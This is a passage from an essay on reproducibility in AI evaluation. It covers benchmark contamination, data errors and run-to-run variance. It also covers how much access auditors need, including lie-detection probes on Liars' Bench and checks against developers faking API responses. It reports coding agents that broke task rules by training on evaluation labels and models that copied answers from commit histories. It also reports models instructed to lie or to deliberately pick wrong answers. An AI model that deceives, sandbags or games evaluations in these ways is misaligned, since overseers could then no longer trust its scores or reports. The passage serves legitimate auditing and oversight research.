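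- The rival gains 4, made up of the same 3 in advantage and 1 from having a yardstick for its own models.

Each cell gives A's result first and B's second.

| | B publishes | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A publishes** | 1, 1 | −3, 4 |
| **A withholds** | 4, −3 | 0, 0 |

If B publishes, A gets 4 by withholding and 1 by publishing. If B withholds, A gets 0 by withholding and loses 3 by publishing. A is better off withholding in both cases, and so is B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both withhold and get 0, although each would have gained 1 if both had published.

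More generally, let g be what a developer gains from its own release, c what it loses, and s what the other developer gains. The dilemma arises whenever g < c < g + s. The numbers above meet this condition, since 2 < 5 < 6.

The assumption that c exceeds g does not hold for every kind of data. A short table of loss figures takes little work to prepare, and a correct proof brings credit without exposing the model, so a developer may gain by publishing either one alone. Releasing task items and transcripts has greater drawbacks, and a developer that publishes them may get less credit.

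The benefit when both developers publish also depends on whether their test data can be compared. If it can't, as with OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves, s falls from 4 to 3. Each developer then gets 0 when both publish, which is no better than when both withhold.

The example also assumes that the developers choose only once, but in reality they release new models every few months and can respond to each other. Suppose that each publishes for as long as the other does, and stops for good if the other stops. A developer that withholds gets 4 once and nothing afterwards, while one that keeps publishing gets 1 each round. Publishing is then at least as good if a developer values each future round at 75% or more of the one before it. Anthropic's reply to OpenAI after 12 days is a real case of reciprocity, but it involved only a few summary figures. Reciprocity is harder to sustain with more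 than two developers, because a company that withholds can still learn from those that publish.

Nobody in the example penalises a developer for withholding. If a customer, a regulator or someone else could impose a penalty greater than 3, each developer would do better to publish, regardless of what its rival did.

Finally, each developer in the example cares only about its own result. Pachocki gives a different motive for publishing the loss data, arguing that the urgent need for shared safety measures outweighed the help to competitors. The table also leaves out the customers, governments and safety researchers who rely on evaluation scores. Being able to check those scores might benefit them so much that publication would be worthwhile overall even if both developers lost by it. The developers would then have no commercial reason to publish, even if each could count on the other to do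 the same.

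## What happens to test data once they are published

A data set can remain available after publication but no longer serve its original purpose. The NASA defect data in the PROMISE repository stayed available but only partly served theirs, because they contained many errors and researchers kept using them long after better data existed. Test items for AI models have the same two problems and a worse one, since a model trained on an item can answer it correctly from memory.

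### Errors in the NASA data

Each row of the NASA data holds measurements of one module, a small unit of a program, and a label marking the module as faulty or not. Because anyone could download the rows, Shepperd, Song and colleagues could search them for impossible values (*Data Quality*, 2012). In PC5, the largest of the data sets, 15,730 of the 17,186 rows exactly matched another row. In MC1, 4,841 of 9,466 rows contained an implausible value. In two other data sets, the first row listed a module with 1.1 lines of code. Shepperd and colleagues found it striking that so few people had commented on this, because 58 of 208 defect prediction studies had used the NASA data.

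The data also circulated in two versions, one from NASA and one from PROMISE, which differed in every data set that both contained. Researchers often did not report which version they had used, so Shepperd and colleagues had to email those with recent papers in *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering* to find out.

The repeated rows matter because researchers train a predictor on some rows and test it on the rest. If the same row is in both parts, the predictor can get it right by memorizing it. Gray, Bowes and colleagues warned in *The misuse of the NASA metrics data program data sets* that most experiments on these data may have reached wrong findings, mainly for this reason. Shepperd and colleagues partly disagree. Real projects contain many modules with the same measurements, so the repeats are fair if the aim is to predict bugs in that same project, but they make a predictor look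 too good if the aim is to show that it would work elsewhere.

Menzies replies that the errors did little harm. His team added more and more errors of the kinds that Shepperd and colleagues had listed, and the predictors performed about as well as before. This is good evidence that such predictors tolerate dirty data. But the team started with data that already contained errors, so the experiment does not show how the predictors would perform on clean data.

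The errors in the NASA data may also have distorted comparisons between prediction methods. An earlier study had found that 17 of 22 methods were statistically indistinguishable on these data. In *Revisiting the Impact of Classification Techniques*, Ghotra, McIntosh and Hassan (2015) repeated the procedure on the original data and got a similar result. When they used the version that Shepperd and colleagues had cleaned, the methods separated into four ranks. A company that relied on the earlier result would have concluded that its choice of method hardly mattered.

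In 2016 *The Jinx on the NASA software defect data sets* reported further errors that the cleaning rules of Shepperd and colleagues had missed. None of these researchers could have found the errors from a published accuracy figure alone, but even with the data public, it took years for anyone to check them thoroughly.

### Data that researchers used for too long

Menzies complains that he still has to review papers that use only data sets from 1981, 1988, 2004 or 2010. In 2023 he wrote that he was usually tempted to reject papers based only on the defect data he had contributed to PROMISE in 2005. He later turned this into journal policy, and in a 2024 call for papers the Automated Software Engineering Journal tells authors to collect newer data from GitHub, a site that hosts open-source projects.

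The old PROMISE data describe outdated software, and researchers have reused them so often that some methods will come out ahead by chance. In the audit by Destefanis and colleagues, a typical defect-prediction experiment tried five methods on ten data sets and scored them in three ways, which gives 150 results. The auditors estimate that researchers published about 1,585 such studies between 2019 and 2023.

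Software engineers can easily replace data that are no longer useful, because open-source projects produce new code and bug reports every day. AI test items are harder to replace.

### How a model comes to know the answers

An AI test item is supposed to show whether a model can work out an answer. Suppose that the developer in the invented 200-task test publishes one of its repair tasks. The answer could reach a later model's training data as follows:

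1. The developer posts the faulty program, the tests and a correct repair on a public website.
2. Other people copy them. A researcher quotes the task in a paper, a blogger explains the repair, and another company posts a transcript of its own model's attempt.
3. Crawlers, programs that collect web pages for training, download some of these copies.
4. The company training the new model filters out the copies it recognises, but a reworded or partial copy gets through.
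5. During training, the model learns to predict the text of the repair along with everything else.
6. In the test, the model meets the task again and reproduces the repair, and the grader records a pass.

Test answers can end up in a model's training data without anyone cheating. If the test's items come from material that is already public, the answers may be in the training data before the test exists.

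A model that can search the web during a test can find information about a test item even if it never saw the item in training. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of this contamination. At the mildest, the search results include web addresses that reveal the benchmark's name or the question number, which steers the model towards pages about the test. At the next level, the model finds material about the question that narrows down the possible answers. At the most serious, it finds a page with both the question and the correct answer, and only has to copy the answer.

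Cutting off web access does not always keep a model from finding the answer, because it may be in the files the model receives. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record past changes to the code. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reported this in 2026.

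Even when test problems are private, a model can find published work that helps solve them, and it can be hard to say whether this is research or contamination. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, most of which the research group Epoch AI keeps private. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that models may search the web because the problems are not online and looking up papers is a normal part of mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved one problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known of the preprint, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

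### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was a standard test of whether a model could repair real software. Its items come from 12 open-source projects. The model gets a description of a problem and the code from before the fix, and must write its own fix that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after experts reviewed 1,699 items from an older one and kept 500.

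In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and contamination as the reasons.

To look for faulty tests, OpenAI took the 138 items that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%, or about 82 items:

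- In 35.5% of the 138, the tests insisted on details that the description did not mention. One test needed a function with the name "get_annotation", so it rejected correct repairs that used any other name.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One description covered a single bug, but the tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

OpenAI chose items that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty items are about 16% of the 500. If no model could pass any of them without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%.

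OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description did not specify. In its written reasoning, the model mentioned the parameter and correctly placed it around version 4.1 of the software, which suggests that it remembered the parameter from training.

OpenAI then searched for memorised items directly. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every item. GPT-5 had the answers and up to 15 turns to vary its approach. A separate AI judge rated how much each reply revealed, and another check excluded cases in which GPT-5 had given too much away. For some items, each model could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description. Gemini did this from an item's identification number alone.

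OpenAI published examples but not how many items each model had memorised. Readers therefore know that contamination affected all three models, but not how many points it added to their scores. Keeping the benchmark private would not have prevented the contamination, because the open-source projects had already published the bugs and their fixes.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, on which it had found less contamination. The best score on its 731 public items rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the items are broken. A human-supervised automated review counted 200 broken items, and a separate team of engineers counted 249.

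Publication helped to spoil these benchmarks, but it also let people find their faults without asking permission. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong discussion, an outsider describes an audit of the entire benchmark that found 15–24% of the items unsolvable. The outsider reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply, but could still make it public.

Private tests have faults too, and outsiders cannot look for them. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12 the next month, which together made up 42% of the set. By then the benchmark was about a year and a half old, and Epoch had published many scores from the faulty version. More readers might have caught the errors sooner,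 although the NASA data show that readers can also miss an error in the first row.

AI may reduce this disadvantage of private tests. OpenAI notes that models can now check items, tests and transcripts for faults that people would have needed far more time and money to find. The owner of a private test can run such a review without publishing anything, but outsiders still have to trust the owner to do it and report the result.

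### Ways to protect test items

The most direct protection is to write new items and keep them private. OpenAI recommends this and cites its own GDPval, a benchmark whose tasks come from experts in various occupations, but admits that the approach takes a lot of resources. Testing can still reveal the questions, though not the answers, to a model's developer, because a frontier model usually runs on its developer's computers and testers have to send the items there. A contract can forbid the developer to keep the questions, and some forms of secure computing could stop it from reading them at all.

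For items that do go online, OpenAI recommends canary strings and password protection. A canary string is a unique run of characters that a benchmark's creator puts in every file. AI developers can search their training data for the string and delete any document that contains it. If a model can reproduce the string, it has probably trained on at least one of the files. The method depends on developers filtering strictly, and it misses copies without the string, such as a blog post that paraphrases a test question.

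A password or encryption prevents an ordinary crawler from reading the file, but people who have the password can still repost its contents. If the author prints the password next to the download link, an AI agent that can browse and run programs may also be able to open the file.

Another approach is to replace old items with ones that are newer than the model's training data. On 1 September 2026, Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Erdős, 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were unsolved as of August, according to its *AI in math*. The problems are public, but at launch there were no solutions to leak. Mathematicians and AI systems have since solved 17 of them. Epoch AI checks the date of each solution against the models' knowledge cutoffs, the dates at which their training data end. At the end of October, the latest cutoff among the models it had tested was June 2026,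 before any of the problems were solved.

Epoch's collection of open problems comes close to what software engineers want from a replication package. Anyone can read the problems, and Epoch links to computer-checkable proofs and transcripts where they are available. But each published solution makes that problem less useful for testing later models, and few fields have a stock of open problems whose solutions a computer can check.

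A private test can also wear out without anyone seeing the items, if developers can take it as often as they like. Suppose that a developer makes 100 versions of a model, each of which would solve 60% of such items in the long run, and tries them all on a private set of 200. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points:

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 200) ≈ 0.035

If the scores vary independently, the best of the 100 will average about 69%, and the developer could announce that score without having improved the model. With only two attempts, the better score would average about 62%. The real effect would be smaller because versions of the same model tend to pass and fail the same items, but the owner of a private test still has good reason to limit the number of attempts. The limit does not work if a developer can submit under several names or has its own copy of the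 test.

### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

A private test gives one developer an advantage if only that developer can see it. Epoch announced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024. OpenAI then used it to promote its o3 model, which scored 25.2% when the previous best was 2.0%. Epoch disclosed OpenAI's involvement around the time of the o3 announcement, but explained only later who owned the problems and who could see them.

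More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems. Most of them thought that only Epoch would use their work, according to a LessWrong post cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch accepts that many contributors did not know about the arrangement and that it should have told them.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI can see all the problems and their solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch was preparing to hold back. Epoch may test any company's model and publish the score, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. OpenAI could therefore study a test that its competitors could not see. Epoch had also needed permission to reveal that OpenAI was involved.

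*FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the LessWrong discussion that started the dispute, quotes Epoch as saying that OpenAI had made a "verbal agreement" not to train on the problems. Even if OpenAI kept to this, a developer could still compare versions of a model on the problems and release the best one, or commission similar problems for training.

The solutions that Epoch holds back allow a partial check. By the time of GPT-5.4, OpenAI had all 290 problems in Tiers 1–3, the easier part of the benchmark, and the solutions to 237 of them. It also had 28 of the 48 problems in Tier 4, the hardest part, with their solutions. Epoch AI compared how GPT-5.4 Pro did on each group:

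| Part of FrontierMath | OpenAI had the solutions | Epoch held the solutions back |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |

Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. The Tier 4 result is the opposite of what memorisation would produce. An earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, showed the same pattern on Tier 4, solving five of the 28 problems that OpenAI could see and ten of the other 20. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports "no evidence of over-fitting", meaning no sign that the model did better on the problems OpenAI could see.

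These comparisons give OpenAI some support, but the groups are small. In Tiers 1–3, the ten-point gap has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so chance could easily have produced it, and a real advantage of that size could easily be missed. The held-back Tier 4 problems may also have been easier, which could hide an advantage on the others. Outsiders cannot judge this because Epoch has published only 12 of the benchmark's problems.

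### Comparing public and fresh items

The same kind of comparison works better with more items. Suppose that an auditor tests a model on 200 public repair tasks and on 200 fresh ones that nobody has published. The model solves 140 of the public tasks (70%) and 116 of the fresh ones (58%), a gap of 12 percentage points. The standard error of the gap is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 200 + 0.58 × 0.42 / 200) ≈ 0.048, or 4.8 points

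Dividing the gap by its standard error gives z = 12 / 4.8 ≈ 2.5. If the model's true success rate were the same on both sets, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 1% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 21 points, so the auditor can be fairly confident that there is a gap but remains uncertain about its size. Halving the standard error would take four times as many tasks.

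All of this assumes the two sets are equally hard. If the fresh tasks were harder by five points, only seven points would be left to explain, and z would fall to about 1.5, which is weak evidence. The auditor could check this by testing an older model, whose training ended before the public tasks existed, on both sets. Any gap in that model's scores should come from difficulty or chance, provided the tasks do not come from older public material, as those in SWE-bench Verified did. The auditor could also write all 400 tasks together, publish 200 chosen at random, and keep the rest for later. The sets would then differ in difficulty only by chance, which the standard error already covers.

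A score gap between equally hard sets still doesn't prove that the developer trained on the public tasks. The developer may instead have tuned the scaffold to those tasks, for example by adding a tool that helps with one common type of bug. That would also make the public score misleading, but searching the training data for copied answers would not reveal the cause.

After the comparison, the auditor can publish the 200 fresh tasks so that others can look for faulty ones. Developers may then train new models on them, so the auditor will have to pay programmers to write and check another 200 for the next comparison.

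## Rerunning a result without owning the model

An outside researcher can usually rerun a software engineering study with just an ordinary computer and a well-prepared replication package. Rerunning an AI result also requires the checkpoint that produced it, the exact scaffold settings and enough money to pay for the model's computation.

Suppose the developer in the invented 200-task test publishes its task items, scaffold, grader and analysis script but keeps the model. An outsider can install everything but has no model to test. If the developer sells access to the model, the outsider can send it the tasks through an API, the interface that customers' programs use to reach a model. The outsider's score is comparable to the developer's only if the API serves the same checkpoint with the same settings.

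Researchers can easily leave a setting out of a report. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had AI coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. To make the runs identical, they fixed each agent's version, the prompt, the type of machine and a budget of 40 experiments with 18,000 seconds of processor time. They left the models' reasoning effort at its default, which was the highest setting for two of the models. Anyone who reran the experiment at a lower setting might test a weaker system under the same name.

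The scaffold also affects the cost. In one comparison at list prices, the same job on the same model cost $0.08 a run with one agent and $1.86 with another, mostly because the provider could reuse more stored input for the cheaper agent.

### When the model changes or disappears

Software engineers have already tried to rerun results that depend on commercial models. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 papers with language-model experiments from the 2024 editions of ICSE and ASE. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models, and 18 of those had a package that looked complete. Only five of the 18 packages were complete enough to run. The researchers ran four of them 30 times and the most expensive one 15 times. They partly reproduced two studies and failed to reproduce the other three.

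Most of the obstacles were already familiar to software engineers, such as missing scripts and unstated software versions. The only obstacle specific to commercial AI was that OpenAI had retired some of the models, which affected at least four of the 18 studies. One of these had tested ways to improve prompts for summarising code, mostly on code-davinci-002. With that model gone, the researchers could rerun only the part that used GPT-3.5 Turbo, and none of the published figures fell within the range they observed.

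A model can also change while its name stays the same. Ten of the 18 packages did not specify the model version. In one study that omitted it, GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9% of a set of Python programs into other languages. Angermeir and colleagues chose a date-stamped version of GPT-4 for their rerun and got between about 46% and 55%. The gap is too large to be due to chance, but nobody can tell whether it came from a different model version, a mistake in the original study or a difference in the rerun.

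Developers can reduce this problem by offering dated versions and keeping them available. OpenAI promises not to change such "pinned" versions in ways that affect their outputs, but Angermeir and colleagues point out that nobody has shown how well it keeps this promise. Brundage and colleagues list problems that evaluators have had with APIs. Some providers switched to weaker or compressed models without telling anyone when their servers were overloaded. Others updated a model in the middle of a test, which made the earlier results useless.

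Even an unchanged checkpoint can behave differently if the developer edits its system prompt, adds a tool or adjusts a safety filter. Outsiders can check for such changes by sending the same prompts at intervals and comparing the answers statistically. This may show that something has changed, but not which checkpoint produced the original score. Cryptographic proof of which model ran could provide that information.

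Outsiders cannot query an unreleased model, and even invited investigators may not be able to. Goyal, Cen and Ho note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) that those who examined the July 2026 incident at OpenAI could not query the main model involved.

### Why one rerun settles little

Language models normally choose each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at temperature 0 the model should always pick the most likely token. Runs still differ at temperature 0 because of rounding. Computers round as they add up long sums, so the result depends slightly on the order of the additions, which can change with the server's load. That slight difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the model may then open a different file and try a different repair.

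Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores on SWE-bench Verified vary between identical runs. They combined three models with two scaffolds and two temperatures, and ran each combination ten times on all 500 items, for 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Temperature 0 did not reliably reduce the variation. Attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

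An average can hide a lot of inconsistency on individual tasks. One of the agents solved 34.4% of the tasks on a typical attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times.

Suppose that a developer and an outsider each run a test n times and compare their averages. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ points, at the usual 5% significance level, each needs about

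n ≈ 16 × (σ / δ)²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. In the 200-task test, where luck decides 100 of the tasks, σ is 2.5 points. Detecting a difference of two points therefore takes 25 runs on each side, or 5,000 attempts each, while a difference of five points takes only four runs. If an outsider runs the test once and gets 58%, that does not contradict the announced 62%. For SWE-bench Verified, Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that a two-point gain takes about nine runs to detect and a one-point gain about 36.

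Scores on individual tasks can vary even more. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six pairings of an agent and a model 52 times each on their flight-delay task. They scored the results by AUC, here the chance that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen late flight above a punctual one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Identical runs of a typical pairing had a standard deviation of 0.0107, while the best and worst pairings' averages differed by only 0.0095. Comparisons based on three runs put the weaker pairing ahead 28–44% of the time. Telling the agents apart reliably would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

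In ten of the 312 runs, the agent's program broke the task's rules on using data, for example by training on the labelled evaluation file. Those ten included the seven highest scores. Excluding all ten runs lowers the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695. The researchers found the violations by checking the code the agents delivered, so an outsider who received only a table of scores would have missed them.

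### What open-weight models restore

When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can download them, keep them and run the model years later. Outsiders can also examine its internal workings. Goyal and colleagues did this with four models of 24 to 72 billion parameters, using one to three data-centre graphics processors at a time and 2.4 processor-hours for their main set of transcripts. That is beyond a laptop but affordable for a university. For models of this size, outsiders can rerun the work almost as freely as in software engineering.

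Outsiders lose some of this control if they pay another company to host the model. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka used open-weight models through hosting services and could specify only a model's name. The services decided which build to run and could change it at any time.

Running a model on one's own machines keeps the build constant, but results can still vary between runs. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five runs of a self-hosted model, GLM-5.1, under the same settings. Of 32 test points, the model passed 15 every time, failed one every time and gave inconsistent results on the other 16. The overall score was much steadier, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale. An outsider can therefore hope to roughly reproduce the overall score, but not every pass and failure.

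Researchers can use open-weight models in place of closed ones to check whether a testing method works, just as they can use Menzies's public reference data in place of a company's secret bug records. A developer could publish its scaffold and grader with results from an open-weight model, and outsiders could rerun that test exactly. They would learn whether the test runs as described and whether the grader makes mistakes, but not whether the closed model solved 62% of the tasks, because a different model has different abilities and may fail in different ways.

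### How much access a check needs

Auditors of closed models usually ask for more access, and developers resist. Goyal and colleagues tested how much more access actually helps, and whether more data or computing power could replace it. Their framework has seven steps:

1. Choose what the auditor wants to find out, such as whether a model's reply is a lie.
2. Choose a measure of how well the auditor does.
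3. Build a probe, a small neural network that takes in what the auditor can see and gives an answer. Train it on cases where the researchers know the truth, and test it on other cases.
4. Choose the resources to vary and the amounts of each.
5. Train and test a probe for every combination of those amounts.
6. Try several probe designs for each combination and keep the best score, so that a poor design does not make a resource look useless.
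7. Draw lines through the combinations that score the same. These are level curves, like the contour lines on a map that join places of equal height.

The lowest level of access provides only the model's answers. The next level adds the model's confidence, and further levels add its hidden layers (the intermediate stages of its calculation), starting with the one nearest the output. In these experiments, data means the number of queries or transcripts, and compute means the number of parameters in the probe. Compute therefore excludes the computation needed to run the model under audit, which is the main computing requirement for rerunning an evaluation.

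The researchers applied the framework to three simulated audits, and repeated each combination 64 times with different random choices.

In the fairness test, the auditor estimates how differently a model treats two groups. If a model approves 70% of one group and 55% of the other, the gap is 0.15. The experiment used 1,650 small classifiers with a wide range of gaps, trained on synthetic data, and gave the probe 4 to 100 queries. With moderately large probes, more queries cut the average absolute error of the estimates by 0.04 to 0.10. Larger probes cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, but more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

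This is expected, because the gap is the difference between two averages of the model's answers. With 50 queries per group, estimating the gap from simple averages would give a standard error of up to 0.10, and access to the model's hidden layers does little to reduce that error.

A dishonest developer could answer an auditor's query with the model's response to some other input. The researchers simulated this with 1,500 small classifiers. For each query, they created an honest response and a false one, taken from a similar input on which the model gave the opposite answer with about the same confidence. They scored the probe by AUC, which here is the chance that it ranks a false response as more suspicious than an honest one.

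With only the model's yes-or-no answers as input, the probe's AUC stayed at about 0.50, regardless of the probe's size or the number of queries. On average, the confidence score added 0.08 and the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added another 0.05, perhaps because it keeps information about the input that later layers lose. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, while larger probes rarely did.

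The result depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In a simpler version, where the researchers did not match the false response's confidence to the honest one's, the confidence score alone gave almost perfect detection. A more determined developer could try to falsify the hidden layers too. Goyal and colleagues argue that this is harder than changing an answer, but auditors would need a good probe and many samples to catch it.

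The lying audit used four open-weight language models and existing transcripts from a dataset called Liars' Bench. In each transcript, a user asks whether a simple statement is true, such as "Bishkek is a name of a city", and the model is instructed either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model is instructed to deceive and gives a wrong answer to a question that it otherwise gets right. The probe is given the question and the reply but not the instructions. It is trained on 100 to 3,000 transcripts.

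The table gives the average AUC for the largest probes. "Word probabilities" summarize the probabilities the model assigned to the words in its reply. The hidden layer is the one nearest the output. The last two columns also include the reply text and word probabilities.

| Model | 3,000 transcripts, reply text only | 3,000 transcripts, with word probabilities | 100 transcripts, with one hidden layer | 3,000 transcripts, with one hidden layer |
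|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.798 | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.925 | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama 70B | 0.877 | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.855 | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |

Access to one hidden layer gave most of the benefit, adding 0.13 on average. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. Going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts added about 0.17 without access to hidden layers but only about 0.06 with it. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

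On Mistral, the probe scored 0.883 with 3,000 transcripts and word probabilities, and 0.884 with 180 transcripts and one hidden layer. These combinations lie on practically the same level curve, so about 17 times as many transcripts made up for the missing layer. On Qwen, more transcripts did not make up for it. Even with 3,000 transcripts, the probe scored far lower without a hidden layer than it did with one layer and 100 transcripts.

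The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With full access and 3,000 transcripts, the average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one of the new settings, a user states a harmful purpose and asks a multiple-choice question about a dangerous subject, and the model deliberately picks a wrong option. The probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing there. When the probes had access to hidden layers, extra transcripts made them slightly worse on new lies, on average. They may have learned details specific to the lies in their training data.

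Access therefore mattered most for detecting manipulation and lies. More data and compute could replace access for the fairness audit, and more data could partly replace it for lie detection on some models.

These figures are a poor basis for setting a legal minimum level of access. The classifiers in the fairness and manipulation audits take only five numbers as input, and the lie detection audit used a benchmark rather than realistic conversations. Each probe also needed training examples with known answers, which an auditor of a closed model may not have. A better method might score higher with the same resources, so the scores are a lower bound on what an auditor can achieve. Goyal and colleagues warn that an access requirement based on one model may not suit another.

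None of the three audits reran a capability score, but two offer a rough guide. The 62% in the 200-task test resembles the fairness gap because it is an average over the model's outputs, so an outsider with the tasks and scaffold would gain more from extra attempts than from seeing hidden layers. Checking that the API serves the model that scored 62% is more like the manipulation audit, in which answers alone were useless.

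### Levels of access and assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, based on how confident an auditor needs to be. They also give very uncertain estimates of what each level would cost.

| Level | Time and cost | Main access | What the auditor can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Black-box access to several checkpoints, with written reasoning and output probabilities; a few internal documents | Whether standard tests reveal obvious problems, taking the company's statements largely on trust |
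| AAL-2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Grey-box access, samples of training and testing logs, staff interviews | Whether a sample of the company's evaluations can be reproduced, and whether customers get the model that the auditor examined |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, training data, continuous monitoring | Whether the company is hiding major training runs or cutting corners |
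| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Full access, tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections | Whether a well-funded company is deliberately deceiving its auditors |

"Frontier AI Auditing" recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 it described AAL-3 as very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible. Reproducing the developer's own evaluations is not expected until AAL-2, although software engineers expect any stranger to be able to reproduce a published result.

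Each level also covers more of the company. An auditor might correctly reproduce the score of a developer's best-known model and miss a riskier one that only the developer's staff use. Auditors cannot probe a model they have not been told about, so higher levels include records of how the company uses its computers. Some checks also need what Brundage and colleagues call outside-the-box access, which covers training data, source code, internal documents and versions of the model without its usual safeguards.

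At the end of 2025, most auditors had the same access as ordinary customers. Those who could test a model before release rarely had it for more than a few weeks. Evaluators rarely, if ever, saw training data, the model's internal workings or even basic documents about how the developer had trained and deployed it. When developers showed a model's written reasoning, they tended to share a few fixed examples. Some developers have since let evaluators work inside the company, but these few arrangements do not give other auditors the same access.

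Goyal and colleagues' results suggest that a modest improvement in access could help lie detection a lot. Access to a single hidden layer, which counts as grey-box access, gave most of the benefit on three of the four models. They want rules to specify access, data and compute together for each type of audit, because rules that specify only access may require too much in one audit and too little in another.

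### Whether access leaks secrets

According to Goyal and colleagues, companies resist giving access because it could expose trade secrets and private information. Even black-box access carries some risk. A rival can collect a model's answers to many prompts and train its own model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. Output probabilities make this easier because they also show how likely the model was to give other answers. Researchers have used APIs to work out hidden features of a model's design and to recover text from its training data, including books.

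Paying customers can already attempt most of these attacks, so an auditor with the same access adds little risk. White-box access is riskier because a developer cannot get its weights back once someone has copied them. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have stolen research secrets from at least two frontier developers. An auditor who works for several companies might also carry ideas from one to another, even unintentionally.

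Brundage and colleagues reply that auditors can work with secrets under controlled conditions. They could use monitored computers in the company's offices, and each could examine a different part so that nobody sees everything. Contracts could make auditors liable for leaks. Companies already do something similar before a merger, when a separate team studies confidential files but takes no part in decisions where the information would create a conflict of interest.

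A secure environment can also protect the auditor's test items, which matters because developers often refuse to promise not to train on them. OpenMined, a group that builds privacy software, has tried such a system with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small models not in commercial use.

Auditors could also ask for less sensitive access. The values of one hidden layer for 100 transcripts reveal far less than a full set of weights, and were enough for good lie detection on Qwen. If a developer refuses even that, an auditor could ask for more queries instead, but this does not work for every audit, as the manipulation results show. A rival could also use a large number of answers to distill the model, so developers would still want limits on what auditors can take away.

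These protections depend on controlling who uses the model and where. They may allow an approved auditor to rerun an evaluation, but a graduate student who doubts the result still cannot download the model and try.

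## What auditors see and what they may publish

Software engineering meets the fourth of the six conditions, that confidential cases stay exceptional. Readers who cannot check a bug predictor built for a telephone company can still rerun similar studies on open-source code. Frontier developers do not meet this condition, since none of those in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index published the code and prompts that outsiders would need to rerun their capability tests.

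Developers increasingly let auditors read the evidence on the public's behalf. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore shows this information to outside evaluators, who report their conclusions.

ICSE awards the "Artifacts Evaluated" badge to authors who show a package only to reviewers, much as a frontier developer may show evidence only to an auditor. But ICSE chooses the reviewers, and authors cannot edit the reviewers' verdict. A frontier developer chooses its auditor, decides what the auditor sees, and usually has some control over what the auditor publishes.

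### From access agreement to public report

METR, the non-profit evaluator that analysed OpenAI's loss data, has published a series of such audits since October 2025. The details differ, but the procedure is roughly as follows, here applied to the invented 200-task test:

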